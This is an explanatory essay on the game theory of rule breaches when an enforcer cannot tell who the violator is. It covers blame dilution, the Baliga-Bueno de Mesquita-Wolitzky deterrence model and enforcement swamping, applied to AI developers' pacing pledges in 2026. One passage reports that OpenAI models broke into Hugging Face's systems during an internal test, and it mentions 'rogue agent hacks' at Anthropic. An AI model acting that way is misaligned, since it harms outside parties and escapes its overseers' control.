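# Violations when several actors are suspects: how one breach changes the incentives of the others

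## How one actor's violation can change another's incentive

When several actors are subject to the same rule, one actor's violation can change what the others stand to gain or lose by breaking it too. This effect is part of game theory, the mathematics of choices whose outcomes depend on what others choose. It is hardest to predict when the enforcer can tell that someone broke the rule but not who.

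Suppose five AI developers each promise to wait 60 days before using a new model to help build the next one. A month after a round of releases, a leaked log from a data centre where all five rent capacity provides evidence that one of them did not wait. The log does not include the customer's name, and all five deny breaking the promise. A regulator has to decide whom, if anyone, to punish. Each developer has to decide whether to keep waiting, which may depend on what it thinks the other four are doing and whom it expects the regulator to blame.

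A breach, or violation, is an act that breaks a rule, an agreement or a promise of restraint. The enforcer is whoever decides on punishment, which is a regulator in this case but could be a state, a court or the other parties to the agreement. A signal is the evidence that the enforcer sees, here the leaked log, and attribution is finding out who committed a detected breach. Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* (2018), which describes a model by Sandeep Baliga, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Alexander Wolitzky, distinguishes three ways a signal can go wrong: a breach that nobody notices, evidence that leads to the wrong culprit, and a false alarm, which is a signal of a breach when none took place.

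Suspicion is the probability that the enforcer gives to one actor's guilt after seeing the signal. If the five developers look equally likely to cheat, and the log is genuine and has a single culprit, suspicion of each is 20 per cent. If everyone then learns that one of them, E, cheats about four times as often as any of the others, suspicion of E rises to 50 per cent and suspicion of each of the others drops to 12.5 per cent, even though the log is the same. Blame dilution is this drop in suspicion of one actor, for a given detected breach, because another has a worse record.

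Blame dilution makes cheating look safer to the four actors with better records, which suggests that one actor's breaches encourage breaches by the others. Economists call actions strategic complements if one actor doing more of them makes others want to do more, and strategic substitutes if it makes others want to do less. Price cuts at neighbouring petrol stations are complements when a cut at one prompts a cut at the other. Fishing trips are substitutes, since every boat already at sea leaves fewer fish for the next. Breaches can be either, and working out when takes a little algebra.

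### When breaching pays

Let k be the number of an actor's rivals that are in breach. The actor breaches when

g(k) > L × d(k)

Here g is what the actor gains by breaching, L is what it loses if the enforcer punishes it, and d is how much its breach raises its chance of punishment. Breaches are complements if g(k) − L × d(k) rises with k, and substitutes if it falls.

The term d is the probability of punishment after a breach minus the probability of punishment after good behaviour, which is above zero when signals mislead. A developer that faces a 40 per cent chance of punishment if it cheats and a 15 per cent chance if it does not has a d of 25 percentage points. An enforcer that punishes more readily raises both probabilities, but it deters more only if the gap between them widens. The formula also assumes that the actor can predict the enforcer's response. This depends on the enforcer's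 commitment, which is its ability to bind itself in advance to a rule of punishment it might later prefer not to follow.

An example shows how d can change. Suppose each breach independently has a 30 per cent chance of producing a signal, there are no false alarms, and the regulator punishes all five developers whenever a signal appears because it cannot tell who is guilty. If a developer's rivals all comply, breaching raises its chance of punishment from zero to 30 per cent. If one rival is already in breach, a second breach raises the chance from 30 to 51 per cent, a rise of 21 points. With four rivals in breach, the rise is about 7 points. As more rivals breach, the developer becomes more likely to be punished even if it complies, so complying reduces its risk by less.

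A second regulator might punish only the guilty and search harder as the number of breaches rises. In this example, its chance of catching a given breacher is 8 per cent when no rival is in breach and increases by 4 percentage points for each rival that is. The table compares the two regulators for a constant gain g of 1.3 and a loss L of 10, in arbitrary units.

| Rivals in breach (k) | L × d if all five are punished together | Net gain from breaching | L × d if the search intensifies | Net gain from breaching |
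|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | −1.7 | 0.8 | +0.5 |
| 1 | 2.1 | −0.8 | 1.2 | +0.1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | −0.2 | 1.6 | −0.3 |
| 3 | 1.0 | +0.3 | 2.0 | −0.7 |
| 4 | 0.7 | +0.6 | 2.4 | −1.1 |

Under collective punishment, the breaches are complements. The example has a tipping point of two, meaning that a developer gains by breaching only when more than two of its rivals are in breach. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no actor gains by changing its own choice alone. The example has two, one in which nobody breaches and one in which all five developers do. If only some breach, at least one developer would gain by switching. With three in breach, for example, each of the three has two rivals in breach and would rather stop, while each of the other two has three and would rather join. Which equilibrium the group ends up in depends on what its members expect of one another.

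Under the searching regulator, the breaches are substitutes, and the only stable outcome is that exactly two of the five cheat. A third would lose by joining them. When breaches are substitutes, each one discourages others, which limits misconduct but need not eliminate it, and the amount that remains may still be too high.

The size of L matters as much as the pattern. If L is 2 instead of 10, L × d never exceeds 0.6 under either regulator. The gain of 1.3 then exceeds L × d at every k, so all five developers cheat whatever they believe about the others.

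Three of the four views of how breaches affect one another concern d in this formula, and the fourth concerns g. In Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky's model, d falls as rivals grow more aggressive, because those rivals draw the blame. A separate argument also predicts that d falls, but doesn't depend on who is blamed. An enforcer with limited staff or sanctions cannot pursue everyone, so each further breach reduces the punishment for the rest. Either way, breaches become complements. On the view that violations make others more cautious, d rises with k, as it does with the searching regulator, and breaches become substitutes. On the racing view of AI development, g rises with k. A developer that waits while its rivals press ahead loses ground, so it gains more from breaking its own promise when more of them have broken theirs.

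All four effects can operate at once, so what counts is the sum. When one more rival goes into breach, the net incentive changes by

[g(k+1) − g(k)] − L × [d(k+1) − d(k)]

and L multiplies only the part about punishment. Where penalties are heavy, arguments about suspicion and enforcement capacity can settle whether breaches spread. Where penalties are close to nothing, those arguments drop out and the behaviour of g decides.

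### Who did it, and how many did

The leaked log raises two questions that are easy to confuse: who committed this breach, and how many developers are in breach. Different evidence answers each. An audit of chip use might show that the five developers together used far more computing power than they declared, which would prove that at least one of them cheated, and perhaps several, without identifying anyone. A whistleblower might identify one culprit beyond doubt but know nothing about the other four. The enforcer needs to know who committed the breach so that it can punish the right party, while a rival deciding whether to abandon its own promise needs to know how many developers are in breach, because its calculation depends on that number, k.

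The parties also learn different things from the same anonymous log. A regulator with five equally likely suspects assigns each a 20 per cent probability of guilt. An innocent developer rules itself out, assigns 25 per cent to each of the other four, and knows that at least one of them has cheated unless the log is a false alarm. The guilty developer learns only that evidence exists. A single log can therefore push four innocent developers towards their tipping point while the regulator still cannot tell whom to punish.

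In the collective-punishment example, a single exposed breach would not be enough to make the other developers violate, because the tipping point is two. If the tipping point were lower, one exposed breach would be enough, and a false alarm could do the same damage as a real breach. Every developer would believe that some rival had cheated, and the first actual breaches would be responses to a breach that never happened. Better attribution helps with this only if it also reassures innocent developers about one another.

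### Restraint among AI developers in 2026

For AI developers, restraint in 2026 has mostly meant pacing, or limiting how fast the capabilities of the most advanced ("frontier") models grow. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark argued that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development, but that a pause would be hard to keep because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo and its inputs have many other uses. They added that "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous", since a developer that kept going while its rivals paused could take the lead. In the formula, d is low and g is high.

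According to the same essay, Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, expects that it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so. An actor facing complements behaves this way, showing restraint only when others do. The remark about inheriting the lead suggests the opposite incentive, since a lone defector's prize is largest when k is zero. The two statements are compatible if verification makes a lone breach risky enough to outweigh the prize, or if the company values a joint slowdown for its own sake. Neither condition is easy to check from outside, and some critics dismissed the promise. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, doubted that the call to slow down was genuine and thought a slowdown impossible anyway, because Elon Musk,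 for one, would never join it.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed in July by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, says that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. The signatories, who include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, did not promise to slow down themselves.

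Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* described the developers' position as a prisoner's dilemma, which is a stronger claim than the employees made. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, a developer gains by racing whatever its rivals do, so g(k) exceeds L × d(k) at every k and there is no tipping point. But developers would also face pressure against slowing down alone if they were willing to hold back as long as their rivals did. The difference matters for policy because reassurance about rivals can be enough in the second case, while a true prisoner's dilemma requires a larger L × d or a smaller g.

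OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after several of its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal test. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic then disclosed it had paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step, but he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions. Each company chose when to stop and when to resume, so there was no shared rule to breach.

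In September, Anthropic's chief executive went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He defined pacing as giving companies enough time to align and safeguard their models, with outside evaluators to confirm it, and said it does not mean halting training. He proposed that every frontier company admit evaluators with employee-like access, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and that democratic governments seek coordination with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed unilaterally only to admitting the evaluators. Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, both responded favourably (Karpf, 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*), though rivals can praise a proposal without committing to it.

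At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would limit how fast AI systems can improve their successors. Anthropic also adopted its own 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, and that wait might lengthen over time, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026). The newsletter post *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Michael Parekh, 2026) added that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, and that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The voluntary wait is less than a quarter of the one he would accept if it also bound his competitors, which is roughly what one would expect from a company that wants to slow down but fears doing so alone.

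No binding pacing agreement exists as of early December 2026. The closest thing to a shared commitment is the accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI, reached with the White House in September. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes it as a self-regulatory plan built on independent audits and internal controls. The companies have since accepted deadlines, including 31 December for hiring an external auditor, but *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pledges remain voluntary. None of the commitments with deadlines limits the speed of development. The United States and China have a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but it doesn't limit the speed of development either.

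So L is small for now, consisting mainly of embarrassment and lost trust. Dave Karpf (2026) raised this objection to Amodei's comparison between embedded evaluators and bank supervisors in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, arguing that the supervisors have an effect because serious government penalties back them. An evaluator can raise d, the chance that a breach comes to light, but this deters very little while L is negligible.

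The problem of an unidentified violator also arises only when several developers are bound by the same rule. Leaked proof that a company had cut short its own 14-day wait would identify the company as Anthropic, because only Anthropic has made that promise. A law requiring every frontier developer to wait would introduce real penalties, and for the first time any of several companies could be responsible for a breach.

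## The view that violations encourage one another by spreading suspicion

The main result of *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) is that breaches are strategic complements when the suspects take blame dilution into account. Each actor is more willing to commit a breach when the others are more likely to, even though none of them gains or loses directly from what another does.

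The paper is about cyberattacks, so it calls the actors attackers, the enforcer a defender and the punishment retaliation. It mentions that pollution and criminal trials raise the same problem, and none of the mathematics is specific to computers.

### How the model works

The game has two stages. In the first, with probability γ, one of n attackers, each equally likely to be chosen, gets an opportunity to attack. Otherwise nobody does, so there is never more than one attack at a time. The chosen attacker knows what it would gain by attacking, x, while everyone else knows only the distribution F from which x is drawn. An attacker that suffers retaliation loses 1, whether or not it is guilty, so x is the gain measured in units of the punishment.

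In the second stage, the defender receives a signal, s, which represents everything it knows about where an attack may have come from, such as the location of the servers and the style of the code. Let πᵢ(s) be the probability of signal s when attacker i has attacked, and π₀(s) its probability when nobody has. One possible signal, the null signal, indicates nothing unusual, so an attack that produces it goes unnoticed.

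An attack costs the defender K. Retaliating against the guilty attacker brings a benefit y, which is smaller than K. This benefit might come from cutting short an attack in progress, a reputation for toughness or the satisfaction of revenge. Retaliating against an innocent attacker brings y − 1, a net loss. Only the defender knows y, and the attackers know its distribution, G. Because y is never negative, the defender would be willing to punish any attacker it was sure was guilty. Much of the older work on nuclear deterrence is about how to make such threats credible. Baliga and colleagues assume credibility so they can study attribution alone.

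An attacker compares its gain with the extra risk of retaliation that an attack brings. Its cutoff, the gain above which it attacks, is

x*ᵢ = Σₛ [πᵢ(s) − π₀(s)] × rᵢ(s)

where rᵢ(s) is the probability that the defender retaliates against i after signal s, and Σₛ adds up the terms for all signals. This is the L × d of the earlier condition for breaching, g(k) > L × d(k), with L set to 1. The difference is that r is not a fixed policy. It depends on whom the defender suspects.

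The defender retaliates against i when its benefit exceeds the probability that i is innocent, which is 1 − βᵢ(s). Here βᵢ(s) is suspicion of i after signal s, and Bayes' rule gives

βᵢ(s) = γ pᵢ πᵢ(s) / { n π₀(s) + γ Σⱼ pⱼ [πⱼ(s) − π₀(s)] }

where pᵢ is i's breach rate, the probability that it attacks if it gets the opportunity, and Σⱼ adds up the terms for all attackers, including i. The top line is the probability that i attacked and produced the signal. The bottom line is the probability that the signal appears at all, from any attacker or as a false alarm. (Both lines carry a factor of n, which cancels.) A rise in i's own rate increases suspicion of i. A rise in a rival's rate adds only to the bottom line, so suspicion of i falls. This is blame dilution in algebraic form.

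In equilibrium, the breach rates that go into the defender's suspicions have to match the rates that those suspicions produce:

pᵢ = 1 − Fᵢ( Σₛ [πᵢ(s) − π₀(s)] × [1 − Gᵢ(1 − βᵢ(s))] )

The innermost term, 1 − βᵢ(s), is the smallest benefit for which the defender will retaliate, and it depends on suspicion. The term 1 − Gᵢ(1 − βᵢ(s)) is the probability that the defender's actual benefit is larger, which is rᵢ(s). The sum is the attacker's cutoff, and one minus F at the cutoff is the probability that the attacker's gain lies above it. The sum leaves out the null signal because, by assumption, the defender never finds it worthwhile to retaliate when nothing seems to have happened. Another assumption is that an attack by anyone makes every other signal at least as likely as it would be with no attack.

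### Two suspects

Suppose there are two suspects, and one of them always has the opportunity to breach (n = 2 and γ = 1). After a breach, a signal points to the right suspect with probability 0.6 and to the wrong one with probability 0.2, and there is no signal with probability 0.2. Without a breach, a signal still points to each suspect with probability 0.05. The enforcer's benefit from punishing correctly is uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.5. The breach rates are held fixed for now, so only the incentives change.

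If both actors breach at a rate of 0.4, suspicion of actor 1 when a signal names it is

(0.4 × 0.6) / (2 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.15) = 0.24 / 0.38 = 0.632

When the signal names actor 1, the enforcer punishes it if the benefit of punishing is above 0.368, which has a probability of 0.263. Breaching raises actor 1's chance of being named from 0.05 to 0.6, so it raises the chance of punishment by 0.55 × 0.263, or 0.145. Actor 1 therefore breaches whenever its gain is above 0.145, about a seventh of its loss from being punished. When the signal names actor 2, suspicion of actor 1 is only 0.21, too low for the enforcer to punish it.

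| Breach rate of actor 1 | Breach rate of actor 2 | Suspicion of actor 1 when named | Chance of punishment when named | Gain needed for actor 1 to breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.750 | 0.50 | 0.275 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.632 | 0.26 | 0.145 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.545 | 0.09 | 0.050 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.727 | 0.45 | 0.250 |

When actor 2 doubles its rate from 0.4 to 0.8, suspicion of actor 1 drops by only about a seventh, but the gain actor 1 needs to make a violation worthwhile drops by nearly two thirds. This happens because this enforcer never punishes anyone whose guilt is less likely than not, and actor 1 is now close to that threshold. A small shift of blame can remove most of the deterrent if the case against an actor was barely strong enough to punish.

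Actor 2's breach rate enters the calculation only in the last term of the denominator, where it is multiplied by 0.15. That number is how much more often actor 1's name comes up after a breach by actor 2 than after no breach. If actor 2's breaches pointed to actor 1 no more often than false alarms do, they would give actor 1 no cover, however frequent they were.

Very poor evidence also removes the effect. The leaked log that fits five developers equally well leaves each with a suspicion of 20 per cent. An enforcer whose benefit is at most 0.5 would punish nobody on that evidence, so a rival's misconduct has no deterrent to weaken. Blame dilution therefore matters most when evidence is good enough to act on but points to the wrong actor fairly often.

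### Why one actor's breaches raise another's rate

Holding breach rates fixed shows how incentives change, but an actor that responds by breaching more also becomes more suspect. To account for this, Baliga and colleagues consider the rate attacker i would settle at, given its rivals' rates, once the defender has adjusted to i's new behaviour. Their Lemma 4 shows that this rate never falls when a rival's rate rises.

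Suppose actor 1's gain is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.241. It then exceeds the cutoff of 0.145 on 40 per cent of occasions, so a rate of 0.4 is actor 1's best response to a rival that also breaches at 0.4. If the rival moves to 0.8 and the enforcer goes on judging actor 1 by its old rate, the cutoff falls to 0.05 and actor 1 would breach about 79 per cent of the time. Once the enforcer adjusts its suspicion of actor 1 to match its new behaviour, actor 1 settles at a rate of about 0.5, with a cutoff of 0.12. The rival's breaches still encourage actor 1's, but much less than they would if the enforcer did not adjust.

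A more aggressive rival also sets off more signals, some of which point to actor 1, so actor 1 can end up facing more punishment. This does not happen in the two-suspect example, where actor 1's overall chance of punishment falls from 5 to 2 per cent when actor 2's rate rises from 0.4 to 0.8 and actor 1's stays at 0.4. But with a tougher enforcer, whose benefit is always between 0.46 and 0.5, every signal that points to actor 1 leads to punishment at either of actor 2's rates. The overall chance then rises from 19 to 22 per cent because more signals point to actor 1.

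But actor 1's incentive to breach does not change in that second case, and its cutoff stays at 0.55. The extra punishments all follow breaches by actor 2, so actor 1 cannot avoid them by complying. The only punishment that matters to its decision is what it would face by breaching beyond what it would face by holding back. An actor may therefore have good reason to resent a reckless rival without having any more reason to comply.

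Here the actor has less to lose from breaching because the enforcer thinks someone else did it. In the earlier example of five developers, a developer had less to lose because, under collective punishment, it would probably be punished anyway.

### Why the breaches do not run away

The 2020 model always has exactly one equilibrium (Theorem 1), even though breaches encourage one another in it. Other settings with this kind of encouragement can have more. Models of crime waves, in which offenders overload the police, often have several equilibria, and the five developers under collective punishment had two stable states, a quiet one and a lawless one.

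The last row of the table shows why. When both actors double their rates from 0.4 to 0.8, suspicion of actor 1 rises to 0.727 and the gain it needs rises to 0.25. Neither actor has become more suspect relative to the other, so suspicion does not shift between them. It rises a little for actor 1 because real breaches now make up a larger share of the signals. Without false alarms, suspicion of actor 1 would be 0.75 at any pair of equal rates.

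If 0.4 for both is an equilibrium, 0.8 for both cannot be one as well. The equilibrium at 0.4 means that each actor's gain is above 0.145 on 40 per cent of occasions. An equilibrium at 0.8 would require the gain to be above 0.25 on 80 per cent of occasions, but a gain cannot exceed 0.25 more often than it exceeds 0.145.

The general proof uses the same idea. Each attacker's preferred rate never falls when the others' rates rise, so a theorem of Tarski's guarantees a highest equilibrium, in which every attacker's rate is at least as high as in any other equilibrium. Suppose there is another equilibrium. The attacker whose rate differs most between the two, in proportion, is at least as suspect after every signal in the highest equilibrium as in the other one, because no rival's rate is higher by a larger proportion. It therefore needs at least as large a gain to justify attacking, so it cannot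 attack more often in the highest equilibrium. It cannot attack less often there either, so its two rates are equal. Since no other attacker's rate differs by a larger proportion, the two equilibria are the same.

Expectations alone therefore cannot start a wave of breaches in this model, so a rumour or a single false alarm cannot tip the whole group into violation. Something else has to change first, such as what an actor stands to gain from a breach or how well the enforcer can detect one.

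By Proposition 2, if one attacker comes to gain more from attacking, every attacker's rate of attack rises or stays the same, and so does the total probability of an attack. The attackers reinforce one another because each additional attack by actor 1 takes some suspicion off actor 2, but this process levels off. If the defender becomes more willing to retaliate, every rate falls or stays the same.

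Proposition 4 concerns how much the attackers' behaviour differs. It assumes that no attacker is harder to detect or identify than another. The attacker that attacks more often is then more suspect and needs a larger gain before it attacks. In the two-suspect example with breach rates of 0.4 and 0.8, actor 1 needs a gain of 0.05 and actor 2 needs 0.33. Their behaviour differs less than it would if both needed the same gain, because the more aggressive actor is deterred by the suspicion it attracts, which also makes the quieter one less likely to be blamed.

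The enforcer therefore cannot safely ignore suspects that seem minor. If it assumed that every attack came from the most aggressive actor, the others could attack without being punished. Baliga and colleagues criticise the US Defense Department's 2018 cyber strategy on these grounds, because it concentrated on Russia and China. Wolitzky told MIT News that such a focus would give North Korea and Iran impunity, and that "imperfect attribution makes deterrence multilateral". More attacks by North Korea and Iran would then take suspicion off Russia and China.

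### A worked case of deterrence unravelling

The paper's Example 1 illustrates the reasoning step by step with a hypothetical contest in which Iran is the defender and Israel and Saudi Arabia are the possible attackers. It is equally likely that Israel has an opportunity to attack, that Saudi Arabia has one, or that neither does. Israel's gain from attacking is 1 with probability 4/5 and otherwise 1/2, and Saudi Arabia's is 1 with probability 1/2 and otherwise 1/4. Iran's benefit from correct retaliation is always 1/4, so it retaliates only if its suspicion is above 3/4.

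At first, an Israeli attack produces signal 1 two thirds of the time and otherwise goes unnoticed. A Saudi attack is equally likely to produce signal 1, signal 2 or nothing, and there are no false alarms. Only a Saudi attack can produce signal 2. After signal 1, the probability that Israel attacked is 16/21, or 0.76, which is just high enough for Iran to act. Iran therefore retaliates against Israel after signal 1 and against Saudi Arabia after signal 2. Each attacker attacks only when its gain is 1, so the attack rate is 4/5 for Israel and 1/2 for Saudi Arabia.

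Iran then improves its detection so that it notices every Israeli attack, but the attacks it used to miss now produce signal 2. This looks like progress, and it destroys deterrence:

1. Signal 2 no longer identifies Saudi Arabia. At the old attack rates, the probability that it means a Saudi attack is only 5/13, or 0.38, so Iran stops retaliating after it.
2. Saudi Arabia no longer faces retaliation and attacks whenever it can. Its rate goes from 1/2 to 1.
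3. Some Saudi attacks produce signal 1, so there are now more innocent explanations of signal 1 from Israel's point of view. The probability that it means Israel drops to 8/13, or 0.62, and Iran stops retaliating after signal 1 too.
4. Israel attacks whenever it can, and its rate goes from 4/5 to 1.

Iran ends up never retaliating, and the probability of an attack in a given period rises from 43 to 67 per cent. Steps 3 and 4 show one attacker's boldness encouraging another, but steps 1 and 2 do not, because they follow from a change in what Iran detects. The connection between signal 1 and each country's attacks stays the same throughout, and Iran loses confidence in it only because Saudi Arabia has become more aggressive. Retaliation collapses completely partly because the authors set Iran's initial suspicion of Israel barely above the level at which it would act. With a wider margin, the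 effects of the same change could have stopped at step 2.

Better evidence does not always have this effect. Baliga and colleagues prove that an enforcer deters at least as much if it reduces false alarms, or if it detects more breaches and identifies the culprits correctly. More detection also helps when the chance of identifying the right culprit stays the same. The enforcer can even benefit from missing a breach if the evidence would have been too weak to justify punishing the actor that committed it. Such evidence deters nobody, and it makes the same signal less convincing when another actor's breach produces it.

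Seeking more certainty can backfire even with a single suspect. In another of the paper's examples, the United States learns to recognise a piece of code that only North Korea uses. Investigators find the code in only a quarter of North Korea's attacks, but when an apparent attack lacks it, the United States becomes more inclined to treat the attack as a false alarm. North Korea's attack rate therefore rises from 1/4 to 1/3, even though the United States has strictly more information.

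### Hiding behind North Korea and Iran

Baliga and colleagues draw their real examples from cyber conflict. According to American officials, Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU, attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang and used North Korean internet addresses to divert the blame. North Korea was a plausible culprit because it had already hacked Sony Pictures. The US National Security Agency also reported that Russian hackers had used Iranian tools to break into organisations in the Middle East. Baliga and colleagues conclude that North Korean and Iranian activity made attacking less risky for Russia and so helped make it more aggressive.

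The cases support only part of that conclusion. They show that attackers like to hide behind others with a bad reputation, but not that Russia attacked more often because North Korea and Iran did. The GRU might have attacked the 2018 Olympics even if North Korea had been quiet, under another disguise or none. Better evidence would be a rise in Russian attacks after a North Korean campaign, but only in the kinds of attack for which North Korea is a credible suspect.

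The two cases are closer to the paper's separate result on false-flag operations, in which one attacker imitates another. In that version of the model, the imitator prefers to copy rivals that are more aggressive, easier to detect, easier to identify or easier to imitate. That result concerns the choice of disguise, whereas blame dilution requires only a signal that could have come from someone else. The known cases are also a skewed sample, because investigators eventually saw through both disguises. An attack whose disguise succeeded would still be attributed to North Korea or Iran.

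Solar Sunrise, a 1998 investigation, is better evidence for the other half of the mechanism, that the enforcer's prior beliefs affect whom it blames. The US Defense Department found intruders in military networks while the country was preparing for possible military action in Iraq. Investigators at first blamed Iraq, and the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, which the attacks had come through. The attackers turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. Iraq's apparent motive had drawn suspicion away from them, though nobody thinks they were counting on that.

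American caution about attacks traced to China is harder to interpret. The Titan Rain and GhostNet intrusions were both traced to Chinese computers, but in each case investigators could not rule out that someone else had used those computers to mislead them. Baliga and colleagues see this fear of false flags as a key reason for American reluctance to retaliate. If they are right, other attackers can make their intrusions look Chinese, and China can blame its own intrusions on others. But the United States may also have wanted to avoid a confrontation with China for reasons unrelated to attribution.

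AI could make it easier for attackers to hide. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that attackers who use the same AI tools would be harder to tell apart, and that an AI system could write code in the style of a known hacking group. But AI may also help investigators connect scattered clues, and some evidence, such as a money trail or a motive, would remain whatever tools the attackers used. In the model, shared tools increase the chance that one actor's breach points to another (0.15 in the two-suspect example), and blame dilution depends on that chance.

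### Tests and extensions since 2020

No published experiment or field study seems to have tested the model directly. A direct test would vary how often one actor breaches, let an enforcer with imperfect evidence respond, and measure whether the other actors breach more. Researchers have tested parts of this sequence, mostly for other purposes.

Baumann and Friehe, in *Proof beyond a reasonable doubt*, studied a laboratory game in which some participants could take from others and a third party could punish them on uncertain evidence. Better evidence affected how often the third parties punished, as the model requires. Potential violators responded strongly to the expected probability of punishment but not to the size of the sanction. This supports the model's account of how suspicion deters, but it fits poorly with the idea that a larger L will make up for a small d.

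*Reverse Deterrence in Racial Profiling* (Hackney and Glaser, 2013) comes closest to testing the full mechanism in an experiment. Participants received very difficult anagrams and had an opportunity to cheat. In one condition, the administrator conspicuously singled out two Black confederates of the researchers for scrutiny. White participants cheated more in this condition than when the administrator singled out white people or nobody. Black participants cheated at about the same level in every condition, so the profiling increased cheating overall.

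The white participants behaved as the model predicts for actors who see suspicion fall on someone else. But the administrator's attention shifted without any change in how often the Black confederates cheated, so the experiment did not test whether one actor's conduct changes the enforcer's beliefs. The model also predicts that the group under suspicion will show more restraint, which the Black participants did not. Race may have affected how participants reacted to the scrutiny in ways that would not carry over to states or companies.

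Kalinowski, Ross and Ross (2021), in *Endogenous Driving Behavior in Tests of Racial Profiling*, compared driving in daylight, when police can more easily see a motorist's race, with driving in the dark. Among drivers whom police stopped in Massachusetts and Tennessee, African Americans were the only group that drove more slowly in daylight. This fits the idea that the more suspect actor becomes more cautious, but it provides little evidence about whether the less suspect ones become bolder.

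Theorists have mostly extended the model in other directions. In *Deterrence and Cheap Talk*, Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2019) built on it and found that a defender can sometimes deter attacks by making unverifiable claims about its strength, and in other cases does better by inducing more attacks. Their model has only one attacker, which removes the effect between suspects. The abstract of the version published in 2022, *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling*, also describes a single attacker. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026) has several deterring states, which vote on whether to retaliate based on noisy evidence, but only one adversary. *Deterrence of Cyber Attackers in a Three-Player Behavioral Game* (2017), an earlier pair of laboratory experiments, also had one attacker. The claim that violations encourage one another therefore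 rests on a proof and on evidence for some of its steps. The proof is sound, but the size of the effect outside the model is unknown.

### Assumptions that matter for AI developers

The view applies to AI developers only if evidence of a breach fits more than one of them, which is plausible. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the attack traffic gave Hugging Face no standard way to identify OpenAI as the vendor responsible, according to *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), and attribution came only when two investigations connected. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists a related problem for treaties: how to tell whether a cloud provider or its customer is to blame for a violation. A provider with a poor record could draw suspicion away from a customer that commits a violation, and a customer with a poor record could do the same for its provider.

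The model also assumes that the enforcer does not see individual breaches but, in equilibrium, has correct beliefs about how often each actor breaches. A rival that breaches more often without anyone realising takes no blame off the others, because the enforcer's suspicion depends on how often it believes each actor breaches. AI developers have no record under a common pacing rule, so an enforcer would have to start from guesses, perhaps based on what each company had said publicly about pacing. A developer that had openly opposed the rule might then draw suspicion away from those that had praised it, even if it never broke the rule.

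The model also assumes that at most one attacker has an opportunity at a time. For cyberattacks, this is mostly a convenience, since the results still hold when attacks coincide, provided that each attack produces its own independent signal and that the costs and benefits add up. Breaches of a pacing rule are less likely to meet those conditions. A developer that skips a 60-day wait is in breach for weeks, during which others may be too, and an audit of their combined computing power would produce one signal for all of them. Evidence that one developer is guilty would then no longer count as evidence that the others are innocent. If the enforcer thought that developers tended to breach together, one developer's bad record could increase suspicion of the rest.

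The model assumes that one attacker's payoff does not depend on what another does, which is the assumption that fits AI developers worst. It is reasonable for Russia and North Korea, since neither has to match the other's attack on the Olympics, but competing developers lose ground when a rival breaks its promise. Adding this effect to the model would strengthen the complementarity. It could also bring back the multiple equilibria that Theorem 1 rules out, because a joint increase in breaches could then sustain itself.

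In the model, an attacker whose gain exceeds the punishment attacks whatever the defender believes. Most developers that wanted to break a promise of restraint today would probably gain more than they would lose to punishment, so the view becomes relevant to pacing only if governments attach serious penalties to breaches.

Even then, the results depend on an enforcer that cannot commit in advance to a rule for retaliation. Baliga and colleagues found that the complementarity partly breaks down when the defender can make that commitment. In the model, punishing one attacker also never makes it harder to punish another, but few regulators have such unlimited capacity.

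## The view that violations overwhelm a limited enforcer

An enforcer can know who broke a rule and still lack the staff, court time or political support to punish them all, so each breach can make the next one less likely to be punished. Economists have used this idea to explain crime waves, riots and tax evasion. In *When Brute Force Fails*, a report to the US Justice Department, Mark Kleiman (2005) called the effect "enforcement swamping" and compared offenders to prey animals, which find safety in numbers.

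### Ten developers and two cases

Suppose a future law imposes the 60-day wait on ten AI developers. A developer gains 1 by breaking the law and loses 3 if the regulator punishes it. The regulator always learns who broke the law, but each case takes months of technical work and litigation, and the regulator can pursue only two. If more than two developers break the law, it picks two at random.

When k rivals are in breach, a developer that joins them has a 2/(k+1) chance of being punished, capped at 1. A developer that complies is never punished, so this chance is d in the earlier formula.

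| Rivals in breach (k) | Chance of punishment | Expected loss | Net gain from breaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 100% | 3.0 | −2.0 |
| 2 | 67% | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| 4 | 40% | 1.2 | −0.2 |
| 5 | 33% | 1.0 | 0 |
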